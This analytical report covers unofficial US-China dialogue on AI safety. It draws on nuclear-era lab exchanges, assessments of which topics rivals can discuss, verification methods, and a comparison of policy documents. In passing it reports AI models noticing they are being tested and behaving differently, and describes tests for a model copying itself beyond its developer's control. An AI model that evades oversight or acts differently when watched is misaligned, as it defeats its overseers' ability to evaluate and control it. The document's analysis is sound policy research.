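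A private initiative had already done some of the preparatory work. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the test site in Kazakhstan. Neither partner could change American policy, but the stations showed that the Soviet government would let American scientists monitor from its territory. The project is perhaps the closest nuclear precedent for unofficial work on AI verification, because it produced a working demonstration.

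### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

The laboratory exchanges are the best-documented case of a rival's list of topics shrinking as it passed through government. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, in October 1994. His hosts gave him a list of eight possible areas of cooperation. The list included environmental strategy and safeguards for nuclear materials. It also included laser fusion, shock-wave physics and computational physics, which are all useful for maintaining or designing warheads.

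Hecker recommended starting with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, along with nonproliferation, the conversion of defence work to civilian uses, and nuclear weapons safety. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards, and an interagency committee supervised it. By Hecker's account, most officials in Washington worried about espionage and about China's links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. These worries had some basis, since during the week of his visit, and without his knowledge, the academy used its desert site to test a device that helped it develop more advanced warheads.

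Under the approved programme, American and Chinese specialists held five major workshops in two years, and in June 1998 they demonstrated in Beijing how to protect and account for nuclear materials. But because the topics were narrower, civilian institutes took a larger part, and Los Alamos lost the close ties it had formed with Chinese weapons scientists. Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting materials and related matters. An AI meeting devoted to incident forms could similarly attract policy staff from each country and very few people who train models.

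The exchanges ended in 1999. A report by a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and newspapers named Los Alamos as the source. A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information through espionage, but urged Washington not to abandon scientific contacts. Hecker stresses that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He has an interest in the matter because he ran the laboratory for most of the 1990s, but the panel's advice supports his view that the contacts had value.

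The limits on the agenda did not protect the programme. Its approved subjects were ways of guarding and monitoring nuclear material, while the scandal was about the design of a submarine missile's warhead. Critics could attack any contact between the laboratories without showing that a workshop had leaked anything. Organisers of AI talks can reduce the risk of disclosure by keeping sensitive topics off the agenda, but this may do little to prevent accusations. If an accusation is made, a record of what participants shared and what their own country gained would be more useful than a restricted agenda.

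The attempt to restart the exchanges failed over that point. In 2004 Hu said he wanted to resume cooperation, and the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, Linton Brooks, was in favour. The Chinese general in charge required a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get agreement in Washington on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Both men had promising topics for future work, including security at the 2008 Beijing Olympics, but the laboratories never resumed the programme.

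Hecker found evidence in Russian publications that Chinese and Russian weapons institutes had worked together since the early 1990s, mainly on the weapons-related science that the Americans refused to discuss with China. The United States, meanwhile, lost one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese programme. It is harder to judge whether a broader exchange would have been worth the help it gave to Chinese weapons designers. Hecker, who thinks cooperation was the right course, says less about that help.

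Talks on some topics continued in a different forum. In 2004 Hecker began proposing joint work on nuclear terrorism, and his Chinese colleagues first replied that China did not have that problem. He moved to Stanford University the following year and continued the discussions there, outside the laboratory programme. The Chinese experts changed their minds after several visits and workshops on the American experience of the September 2001 attacks. The two countries then worked together to secure radioactive materials near Olympic venues, improving protection at 11 facilities. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) lists security against nuclear and radiological terrorism among the main topics of the Stanford programme from 2014 to 2020.

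Unofficial talks on nuclear security have continued even after competition between the governments stopped their own engagement. In July 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative held a Track II meeting on the subject with two Chinese organisations near Beijing (NTI, 2026). This is encouraging for talks on AI misuse by non-state actors. It also suggests that an organiser need not drop a topic because one side shows no interest at first.

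### How far the comparison with AI holds

The best-known nuclear cases are a biased sample. People remember the joint experiment because treaties followed it, and participants wrote much of the early history of Pugwash. Kraft and Sachse say those accounts present it as a remarkable success, while historians still know little about its internal workings. Lesser-known talks, such as the US-China Track 1.5 dialogues on nuclear weapons, achieved less. Brad Roberts of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reviewed those dialogues in 2020. In Hecker's summary, Roberts found that they had improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrine and terms but had not led to sustained policy change or reduced mistrust much. He recommended more consistent meetings, clearer official support and a sharper focus on practical ways of reducing risk, because broad conceptual exchanges alone would not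 be enough.

Nuclear activity also leaves physical traces that outsiders can measure. Plants that process used reactor fuel release a gas called krypton-85. In the same 1963 newsletter, the German physicist Otto Haxel used the amount of this gas in the air to estimate how much uranium the world's reactors had consumed. The gas corresponded to 65 tonnes of uranium. Civilian reactors could explain at most 10 tonnes and bomb tests about a tenth of the total, so he concluded that more than 40 tonnes came from military reactors. Outsiders may be able to track the chips and electricity used in AI training, but neither shows what a model can do, and researchers are still developing methods for checking that.

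Who should attend AI safety talks depends partly on who owns the technology. The physicists at Pugwash included veterans of the wartime bomb project, who understood the weapons and did not need a company's permission to discuss them. Private companies now hold much of the comparable knowledge about advanced AI, and their employees may have commercial secrets to protect as well as national ones. Governments also owned every warhead, so they could carry out a test limit themselves, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover companies.

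New seismic data upset the agreement in the 1958 experts' report within months, even though the basic physics was stable. A similar problem is more likely with AI, because developers change their models and training methods so quickly that a shared test could be out of date before both governments had approved it. Talks may do better to agree on a procedure for updating tests than on the tests themselves.

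Safety and capability are also harder to separate in AI, because some safety methods directly improve the product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on human judgements of its answers, which makes it both better behaved and more useful. They use the term "capability externalities" for improvements in what AI can do that are a side effect of safety research. A code lock, by contrast, does not make a bomb more powerful, although it may make a government more willing to send bombs to distant bases.

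On the other hand, AI researchers publish much more than weapons designers ever did, and participants can discuss published methods without disclosing anything new. But openness also weakens the comparison with nuclear weapon locks. A permissive action link works because the bomb stays in the custody of people who want it locked. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it can try to remove its safeguards, even if Washington and Beijing have taught each other how to build them.

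## Which topics can be discussed without helping the other side

Later nuclear weapon locks were hard to share because doing so could leak sensitive information. Two analyses cover which AI topics rivals can discuss without a similar leak. In May 2024, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of IAPS listed topics that unofficial talks could cover without such leaks. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of safety research in which rival states might cooperate. Both teams are comfortable with rules and procedures but more cautious about testing AI models. Later researchers disagree with them most about testing.

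### What a conversation can give away

Guest and Williams consider two hazards. Proliferation means spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. Dual-use capabilities have both civilian and military uses, such as skill at writing code, which helps ordinary programmers and people planning cyberattacks. Unintended capabilities disclosure means revealing how advanced a country's systems are when its government wanted to keep that secret. Either can happen without the other. An engineer might help a rival by explaining a training method without mentioning a test score, or might reveal a country's lead by boasting about a score without explaining how to match it.

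If a rival learns that another country's AI is very good at defending computer networks, it may invest in better cyberattacks or choose a strategy that doesn't depend on them. If it learns that the AI in some critical infrastructure is easy to fool, it can attack that system. A government may also act more boldly once it is less uncertain about its opponent's strength.

Participants can reveal capabilities without meaning to. If someone mentions that a company has started testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the company has a model that could show it. A company that suddenly tightens its safety measures can give the same impression, and so can a delegation that insists on discussing AI-designed biological weapons before anything else. Some participants may also share secrets deliberately, hoping to build trust.

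It is less clear whether disclosure makes a race between AI developers more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models with different results. In the earlier model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the danger rises when developers know more about each other's capabilities. In the later model, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this happens only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of finishing first. A leak could even calm a race by correcting an exaggerated fear of the other side. Guest and Williams therefore rely mainly on the national security argument. They also suggest debriefing participants after a meeting to help them notice if they have formed a distorted impression.

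### The lower-risk list

Guest and Williams group their topics under seven themes. The table shows what they consider lower-risk under each theme and where they think the risk increases.

| Theme | Lower-risk discussion | Where the risk increases |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and attempts to make models misbehave | Technical details of a developer's own systems |
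| National regulation | What each country has learned from regulating AI | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| International governance | New institutions, and red lines that no AI system should cross | Evidence from unreleased models |
| Preventing spread to third countries | When researchers should withhold findings; possible joint institutions | How companies protect their models from theft |
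| Routes to accidents or misuse | Published research and its implications | Problems that developers have seen in unreleased models |
| Technical safety methods | Methods that do little to make AI more useful | Methods that also improve performance |
| Model evaluations | Rules for auditors; tests of whether AI could evade oversight | Tests of offensive capabilities |

For most of these themes, the risk depends less on the topic than on where the information comes from. A discussion of red lines reveals little if participants draw on published research, but it may reveal a great deal if they describe what an unreleased model did last month. An organiser can't control this just by choosing a session's topic, so participants also have to agree beforehand to use only public material. Company staff may need to ask their employers what counts as public.

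Technical safety methods are different, because the method itself may help a rival build better AI. Guest and Williams looked for methods with few capability externalities and chose three examples:

- **Multi-agent safety** concerns what happens when AI systems interact. Simple trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" in financial markets in 2010, and more advanced systems from different countries could also set each other off.
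- **Power aversion** means preventing an AI system from seeking money or influence that nobody told it to acquire. It may make the system less capable, since some tasks require influence.
- **Anomaly detection** means noticing when a system behaves strangely, for instance because it has received an input very unlike its training data. It can slow a product down with false alarms.

Even so, researchers can't always predict which work will improve capabilities. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, seems to have contributed to techniques that let models handle longer texts. Guest and Williams expect many safety insights to help capabilities at least a little, and they don't settle how much of that help is acceptable.

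A safety method can also have uses that its inventors would dislike. Filters that block harmful requests may stop a terrorist from getting help, but the same technique could block political speech, and the Chinese government requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". American participants would have to consider this before sharing the technique, even if it gave China no military advantage.

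On evaluations, Guest and Williams distinguish offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from evasive ones, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself to a server outside its developer's control. Evasive capabilities would help a system with unintended goals escape human oversight. They accept technical discussion of tests for evasive capabilities, as well as general rules about how much access auditors should have and how to keep them independent. They leave out the technical details of tests for offensive capabilities.

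Testers often try to bring out the worst a model can do by using carefully chosen prompts or extra training, which is known as elicitation. Anyone who learns a good method for eliciting help with a weapon can use it to get that help. A country may also prefer that a rival can't measure the country's offensive capabilities well, because that makes them harder to plan around. It is harder to imagine a government using an AI system's ability to escape oversight as a weapon against another country.

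The distinction is useful but imperfect. A test of whether a model can copy itself also measures how well it acts independently, which interests anyone who builds AI agents. Some advice about testing makes sense only for models above a certain level, so a participant who offers it implies that their country has such a model.

### Four hazards in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues look at closer contact than conversation, including joint research and joint testing. They consider four hazards:

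- **Advancing the frontier:** safety research makes the world's most capable AI systems more capable, when one country would rather have had that gain to itself.
- **Advancing the rival:** the other country gains more than its partner does.
- **Exposing sensitive information:** the work reveals secrets about other strategic technology. For example, researchers who estimate the damage from AI cyberattacks may need to know the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
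- **Opening a way to do harm:** a partner hides a flaw in shared software or misuses shared equipment.

They then rate each hazard in four areas of technical work.

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Advancing the rival | Exposing sensitive information | Opening a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
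| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident, criteria for companies' safety frameworks or general standards for protecting models from theft. They are the safest topic to discuss because writing them mostly means recording what everybody already knows, and it requires no access to anyone's AI systems. The remaining problem is political, since countries and companies can shape standards to suit themselves. Bucknall and colleagues give an example in which Chinese companies promote standards in an international body and China then applies those standards to foreign companies in its market, but they regard this as the exception.

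Verification is a relatively safe topic because checking a claim reveals less than investigating a system. Somebody who receives a dataset and checks whether a developer trained a model on it learns only whether the developer told the truth, while somebody who works out what the training data was learns something new. The parties can also agree in advance what they will check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

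Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre may notice its security systems, and engineers who design checks for a chip may need to know a lot about how it works. A partner could also hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Shared infrastructure, meaning the equipment and software that support safety research, is riskier because it has so many uses. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. Such infrastructure is also open to tampering, and building it on existing national facilities may reveal how they work. Sharing does make it easier for each partner to notice what the other is doing. Some infrastructure is fairly harmless. For example, Britain's AI Security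 Institute has published testing software called Inspect, which other countries can use without learning anything about British computing facilities.

Evaluations are riskier to discuss than verification, mainly because of elicitation, the methods testers use to find a model's limits. These methods can also make the model better. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A good test also gives a rival a score to aim for. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats require specialist knowledge that governments want to protect, and joint testing may give a partner access to the model itself. Tests for false or biased content avoid most of these problems, as does research on test reliability, such as how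 to tell whether a model saw the questions during training.

The gap between the areas is small. Verification and evaluations have the same rating for opening a way to do harm, and they differ by only half a step on each of the other hazards. Nothing in the table rates above moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues state that their ranking doesn't mean rivals should avoid infrastructure or evaluations. Differences within an area can be larger than those between areas. For instance, comparing published testing software is probably safer than designing a verification device that requires a chip's blueprints.

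### What experts could discuss under verification

"Verification" can mean checking another party's claims or showing that a system meets its specification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines it in the second sense in its glossary. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including China and the United States, helped produce that research agenda. Bucknall and colleagues include both meanings and describe several kinds of work.

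Verifiable audits let outsiders confirm that a reported test result is accurate. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a model, run an agreed test, and prove mathematically that the fingerprinted model produced the result. Nobody else would need to see the model. Experts could discuss who should choose the test and what the proof must cover.

Checks on computing use compare what a data centre could have done with what its owner declares. Suppose 10,000 chips are available for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days. The owner declares 200,000 for training a model and 70,000 for answering customers. The remaining 30,000, a tenth of the total, could be idle time or undeclared training. Power meters could help distinguish the two by showing how hard the chips were working. Participants could discuss how large a gap an inspector should accept, without naming any real site.

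Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a specified property. Engineers have used it on ordinary software for decades, but current methods can't provide strong guarantees about how the most capable AI models will behave. Casper and colleagues list narrower uses, such as proving safety properties of code written by AI or of the software that confines an AI system.

Content provenance concerns where text, images and video came from. Developers can add a hidden watermark to AI-generated content or attach a signed record of its origin. People can remove watermarks, but Casper and colleagues think the biggest obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. Standards are a suitable topic for talks because both sides benefit from following the same one, much as drivers benefit from following the same rule at a crossroads. A common standard would help against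 deepfakes but do little about biological weapons or loss of control.

Since 2025, researchers have proposed much more specific ways to check large AI projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what states do with thousands of AI chips over several months. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A cheating government would have to defeat all the methods in use. The methods that rely on people need the least preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. States could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

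Later papers address parts of that list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world, instead of each chip or server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, although it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It adds that the strictest kind of audit, which would look for active deception, isn't yet feasible. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), current methods can find a large data centre, but it is unclear whether they would find a site the size of a single equipment rack. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check limits on the research itself, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready, and Scher warns that others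 may prove undesirable.

These unsolved problems suit a dialogue because neither side has a finished solution to protect. But testing whether a check works means thinking about how to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues want verification tools developed in public so that outsiders can find hidden flaws, but Guest and Williams advise against discussing details of protective measures that would help someone get around them. A sensible compromise would be to discuss designs that still work when a potential cheat understands them, such as a cryptographic proof, and leave out those that depend on secrecy, such as intelligence methods.

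Governments may first gain practical experience with such checks by enforcing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections of data centres and a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. The paper presents export enforcement as a chance to test methods for wider AI agreements, though China may not welcome tools that the United States first used to enforce restrictions against it.

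Verification also can't replace evaluations. Inspectors might prove that a developer stayed below a limit on computing power, but Baker and colleagues point out that somebody must still show the limit makes the world safer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a stand-in because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough for a better standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that nuclear inspectors have physical measurements, but AI has no equivalent that could detect harmful outcomes before they happen. If a dialogue covered verification but not evaluations, participants might learn how to confirm a test result without knowing which results should worry them.

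### A biological test at three levels of detail

A safe topic can become dangerous as the discussion gets more detailed. One example is comparing how participants test whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon.

The delegations could begin by discussing which abilities to test. The list might include answering questions about virology, troubleshooting laboratory work and planning a project. Researchers have reported that leading models outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of virology laboratory work, so a list drawn from published studies would reveal almost nothing. The main risk is that if one delegation insists on adding an obscure ability, the others will infer that it has seen a model with that ability.

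Next, participants could discuss what result should trigger action. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Suppose 10 out of 100 beginners complete a harmless laboratory task using only the internet, and 25 out of 100 complete it with AI. The success rate with AI is 15 percentage points higher, or 2.5 times as high. On a harder task, the rate might rise from 1% to 4%, which is only 3 points but four times as high. A rule triggered by a 10-point increase would apply only to the first result, while a rule triggered by a tripling of the rate would apply only to the second. Without using real results, participants can debate which rule is better and whether a developer that crosses the threshold should add safeguards or refrain from publishing the model.

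The risk grows when participants choose a threshold for real models. If a company objects to a threshold because its next model will exceed it, the company has disclosed that model's capabilities. Real data might also show an attacker which step beginners most often fail at, and therefore where to seek help. Participants can avoid both problems by working with published studies or made-up data.

Finally, they could exchange the test questions, elicitation methods and results, but this is too dangerous for an unofficial meeting. Questions and model answers may contain the knowledge that an attacker lacks, and the scores show how capable each country's models are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that researchers who carry out or publish such studies may accidentally break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Sharing the questions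 could also ruin the test, because a model trained on them may score well without having the ability.

Participants can safely discuss how to express a threshold, but the discussion stops being safe when they use private results to set one.

Rival states can still safely share some of the more detailed work. Researchers often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and the states could compare these tasks without sharing scores.

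Software could eventually allow tests that neither side can see in full. Casper and colleagues describe a double-blind arrangement in which the evaluator can't see the model's parameters and the developer can't see exactly which tests the evaluator runs. The developer's government might then agree to reveal only whether the model crossed a threshold. The number of questions would still need a limit, because a rival could work out a whole-number score from 1 to 100 with seven yes-or-no answers by halving the range each time.

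### Where the rankings are open to challenge

Both analyses are expert judgement. Nobody has counted how often dialogues on each topic leaked something useful, so the difference between "minimal" and "moderate" isn't based on measurement. All 22 people who wrote the Bucknall paper list Western institutions, and a Chinese group might rate the same areas differently. For example, it might consider inspectors in a data centre more dangerous than a conversation about testing methods.

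The two countries also have different things to hide. Anyone can test an open-weight model, so a Chinese developer that has published one reveals little by discussing what it can do. An American company that keeps its best model private would reveal more in the same conversation. A rule that lets participants discuss only released models would narrow this difference.

Casper and colleagues most directly challenge the low ranking of evaluations. They use "areas of mutual interest" for work in which competitors can cooperate with little downside, and cite Bucknall and colleagues in support. But they include risk evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider harder to cooperate on, along with some verification mechanisms, risk-management standards, risk thresholds and shared incident reporting. The contributors come from organisations such as Tsinghua University, Alibaba and Huawei in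 China, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West, so some people who build and test models in both countries support the idea. National policies in both countries also call for testing AI systems.

The disagreement is more about emphasis than facts. Casper and colleagues make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and it is much easier to agree that a kind of research is important than to hand over a test. Still, they give a good reason to spend more time on evaluations than a ranking by hazard would suggest. Several developers say they can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones by common benchmarks. The contributors think better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within months. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in April 2025, before some of this evidence existed.

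AI models increasingly notice when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. This problem is useful and fairly safe to discuss. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo's tests couldn't provide reliable evidence about the model's real behaviour. The problem affects developers in both countries. It falls under evasive capabilities, which Guest and Williams consider safer to discuss, and much of the research is public.

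Other critics object to cooperation on almost any topic. An op-ed in Force Distance Times (2024), which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, carries on its website, argues that China turns cooperation on public goods into a weapon and that AI safety is the latest example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, treats safety as something that can benefit every country. RAND makes a narrower objection than the op-ed, that safety technology is often dual-use. Choosing topics carefully can address much of RAND's concern, but not the belief that Beijing will exploit any contact. It also doesn't protect participants from spying during the trip, which Guest and Williams deliberately leave out of their analysis.

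Neither analysis measures benefits, which is the biggest gap. Suppose discussing one topic brings a country 1 unit of harm and 2 of benefit, while discussing another brings 3 of harm and 8 of benefit. Ranking topics by harm favors the first, although the second would leave the country 4 units better off than the first would. Participants may also learn the least from discussing protocols, the safest area in the Bucknall table. Guest and Williams acknowledge that several of their topics would be more productive if participants could use non-public information.

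The safe topics can still be useful. A shared incident form can help both countries, and scientists who discuss a published experiment with the other side can find out whether their counterparts take it seriously, which they couldn't learn from the paper.

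## Where policy documents and experts in both countries agree

Talks on a topic that is safe to discuss can still achieve nothing if one of the governments has no interest in it. Researchers have looked for shared interests by comparing what officials and companies in the US and China write about AI, and by asking people with experience of talks between the two countries which topics are worth the effort.

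### What 44 documents had in common

In April 2024 Siddiqui and colleagues gathered 44 policy and corporate governance documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They picked out 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or kind of governance measure each addressed. They then rated the overlap between the two countries in each category as strong, moderate or weak.

The researchers found strong overlap on transparency (how far people can see how an AI system works) and reliability (whether it works as intended). Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities and evaluations, and weak on privacy and on controls over the inputs to AI development, such as computing power.

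A strong grade doesn't necessarily make a topic worth discussing, because almost any government can write that it wants transparent and reliable AI without giving anything up. Siddiqui and colleagues did not choose topics by grade alone. They proposed that the two governments discuss dangerous-capability evaluations and ways to keep AI from non-state actors. They assigned reliability and adversarial testing (trying to make a system fail) to talks on technical standards, and content provenance to industry groups. For Track II talks, they recommended emerging approaches to safety and governance, especially any on which the two countries may already have common ground. This division is sensible because officials can start from texts their governments have approved, while private experts are freer to work on ideas that no government has adopted.

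American and Chinese documents approach dangerous capabilities differently, which the moderate grade does not show. American documents treated help with chemical weapons as a capability that models might have and developers should test for. Chinese documents tended to list chemical hazards under prohibited content, which AI services must not produce. A developer can comply with a content rule by adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A capability test is meant to show what the model could do without the filter, which matters most for open-weight models because their users can try to remove it. The same model could therefore pass a content check and fail a capability test. Two delegations could agree that AI must not spread knowledge of chemical weapons but adopt quite different measures to prevent it.

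The grades are also less precise than they look. Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure how consistently different readers put the same passage in the same category. Suppose two readers each decide that half of 100 passages concern transparency, and they agree on 80 of the 100. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so they have reached 30 of the 50 further agreements possible. That gives 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, a common scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With that much disagreement, a few disputed passages could turn a moderate grade into a weak one, particularly in a category with few passages.

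The sample also had more than twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, which gave each topic more chances to appear on the Chinese side. Much of the American material came from a single text, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The Chinese documents of the time contained little about loss of control, so the comparison is a poor guide to one of the topics that organisers most often include.

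### What newer documents would change

The main new Chinese text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI, published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that experts from research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped write the revised version (2.0). The framework isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States would with similar guidance. They also think its drafters were writing mainly for Chinese ministries and companies. If so, it is better evidence of what Chinese officials think than a text written for diplomats would be.

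In the United States, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes how Trump replaced Biden's policy with one of sustaining American dominance in AI. The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed another executive order, on advanced AI and security. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls it the first time the administration has directly engaged with testing frontier models before release.

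The table applies the three grades to these newer texts. The new grades are judgements based on a few leading documents, without a fresh count of passages.

| Topic | Overlap in April 2024 | Likely overlap now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Strong | Strong | Both governments still promote testing and robust systems |
| Transparency | Strong | Moderate | China has new labelling standards; the United States rescinded Biden's order |
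| Dangerous capabilities | Moderate | Strong | Both governments now treat weapons-related misuse as a risk of AI models |
| Evaluations | Moderate | Moderate | Both want more testing, but of different things |
| Loss of control | Little Chinese text | Moderate | Framework 2.0 covers it; recent US orders concentrate on other risks |
| Privacy | Weak | Weak | The main new documents show no convergence |
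| Controls over inputs | Weak | Weak | The United States dropped its reporting rule for large training runs |

Dangerous capabilities are the topic that most deserves a higher grade. Framework 2.0 warns that terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The American plan likewise calls for testing frontier models for national security risks and screening customers who order synthetic DNA. The remedies still differ. One Chinese countermeasure is to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of a model's training. AI scientists from both countries could usefully examine this approach, for example by asking how much ordinary chemistry a developer would also have to remove.

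Evaluations are harder to grade as a topic. Sheehan and Singer note that China's Framework 2.0 recommends a national system for assessing AI safety, and the American executive order sets up its own testing process. But the American tests are classified and concern hacking. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three agencies use them to set the threshold at which a system becomes a "covered frontier model". The Chinese framework rates risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A medical chatbot with 100 million users might rank high under the Chinese scheme but fall outside the American one because it is poor at hacking.

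The two countries also differ over whether a developer needs permission to release a model. The American order lets companies volunteer a model for government review up to 30 days before its wider release, as Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) adds that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. In China, developers must file a model with the regulator before launching it. Talks about how to test models are therefore more promising than talks about who may release them.

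In 2024, Chinese policy texts said little about loss of control, while Biden's order listed the ability to evade human control among the dangers of powerful models. China's Framework 2.0 now has an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, with human control listed first, and its drafters suggest "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. The American plan calls for research into controlling AI systems, but the June 2026 order is mainly about cybersecurity. Organisers of talks might now worry that the American side, rather than the Chinese, lacks an official text to refer to.

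Agreement remains weak on controls over inputs. Biden's order required companies to report very large training runs, a requirement that ended with the order. The American government still restricts access to computing power, but mainly for China and other countries. Framework 2.0 controls one input by excluding weapons-related data, but this has little in common with limits on chips.

Open-weight models are a newer area of partial agreement. Sheehan and Singer describe Framework 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, including the risk that criminals will find it easier to train malicious ones. They find its proposed remedy unsatisfying because it amounts to better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. The American plan also encourages open models, citing their "geostrategic value". Both governments therefore favour open models at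 home, and their experts could discuss how to make these models safer without either side having to defend a ban.

Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, however, so it is a poor guide to priorities. Sheehan and Singer note that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding rules on AI, and they don't expect that to change. Shared text about biological weapons is good evidence that Chinese officials will recognise the topic, but much weaker evidence that they would spend money or political capital on it.

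### One Chinese word for safety and security

Comparing documents is reliable only if similar words have similar meanings. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, which in English usually means protection from accidents and unintended harm, and security, which usually means protection from hostile people. Translators have to choose between these words, and their choices vary. The regulator's English title for its framework uses "Safety", while a summary of the first version by the law firm Haynes Boone, *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, uses "Security". The English version of a pledge on AI *anquan* that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 uses "safety and security".

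Scott Singer saw a surprising consensus between Chinese and international developers in that pledge, which included commitments to test models. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this. Its main evidence is a Chinese standard for AI services, released in March 2025, to which 10 of the 17 companies contributed. The standard lists 31 safety and security risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". It also requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Many of the 31 risks would be familiar abroad, but a set of sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

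China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu recommended none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's model named some programmes and promoted official ones. This was a handful of questions to three models, but it illustrates how a company can sincerely promise to test its models and mean something a foreign reader would call censorship.

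Chinese developers may still test their models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, as well as for political content. The standard shows only what the state requires of them, and China Media Project accepts that they also have internal benchmarks, which vary from company to company. American policy also covers political content, since the AI Action Plan recommends evaluating Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points. If an agenda item is just "AI safety testing", each delegation can interpret it according to its own concerns. Naming the hazard, as in "tests of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent", removes most of the ambiguity.

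### What each side means by control

"Controllable" has caused similar trouble. At China's main AI conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI that is "secure and controllable". In Chinese rules on buying computer equipment, the phrase has an older association with reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, the second meaning Kimmel warns about. Sheehan and Singer suggest another concern, that AI which escapes human control would also escape the Party's control. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue define controllability more narrowly, as the ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decision-making and output. An American who endorsed Xi's phrase with that definition in mind could later find that Chinese officials had cited the endorsement to justify replacing American software.

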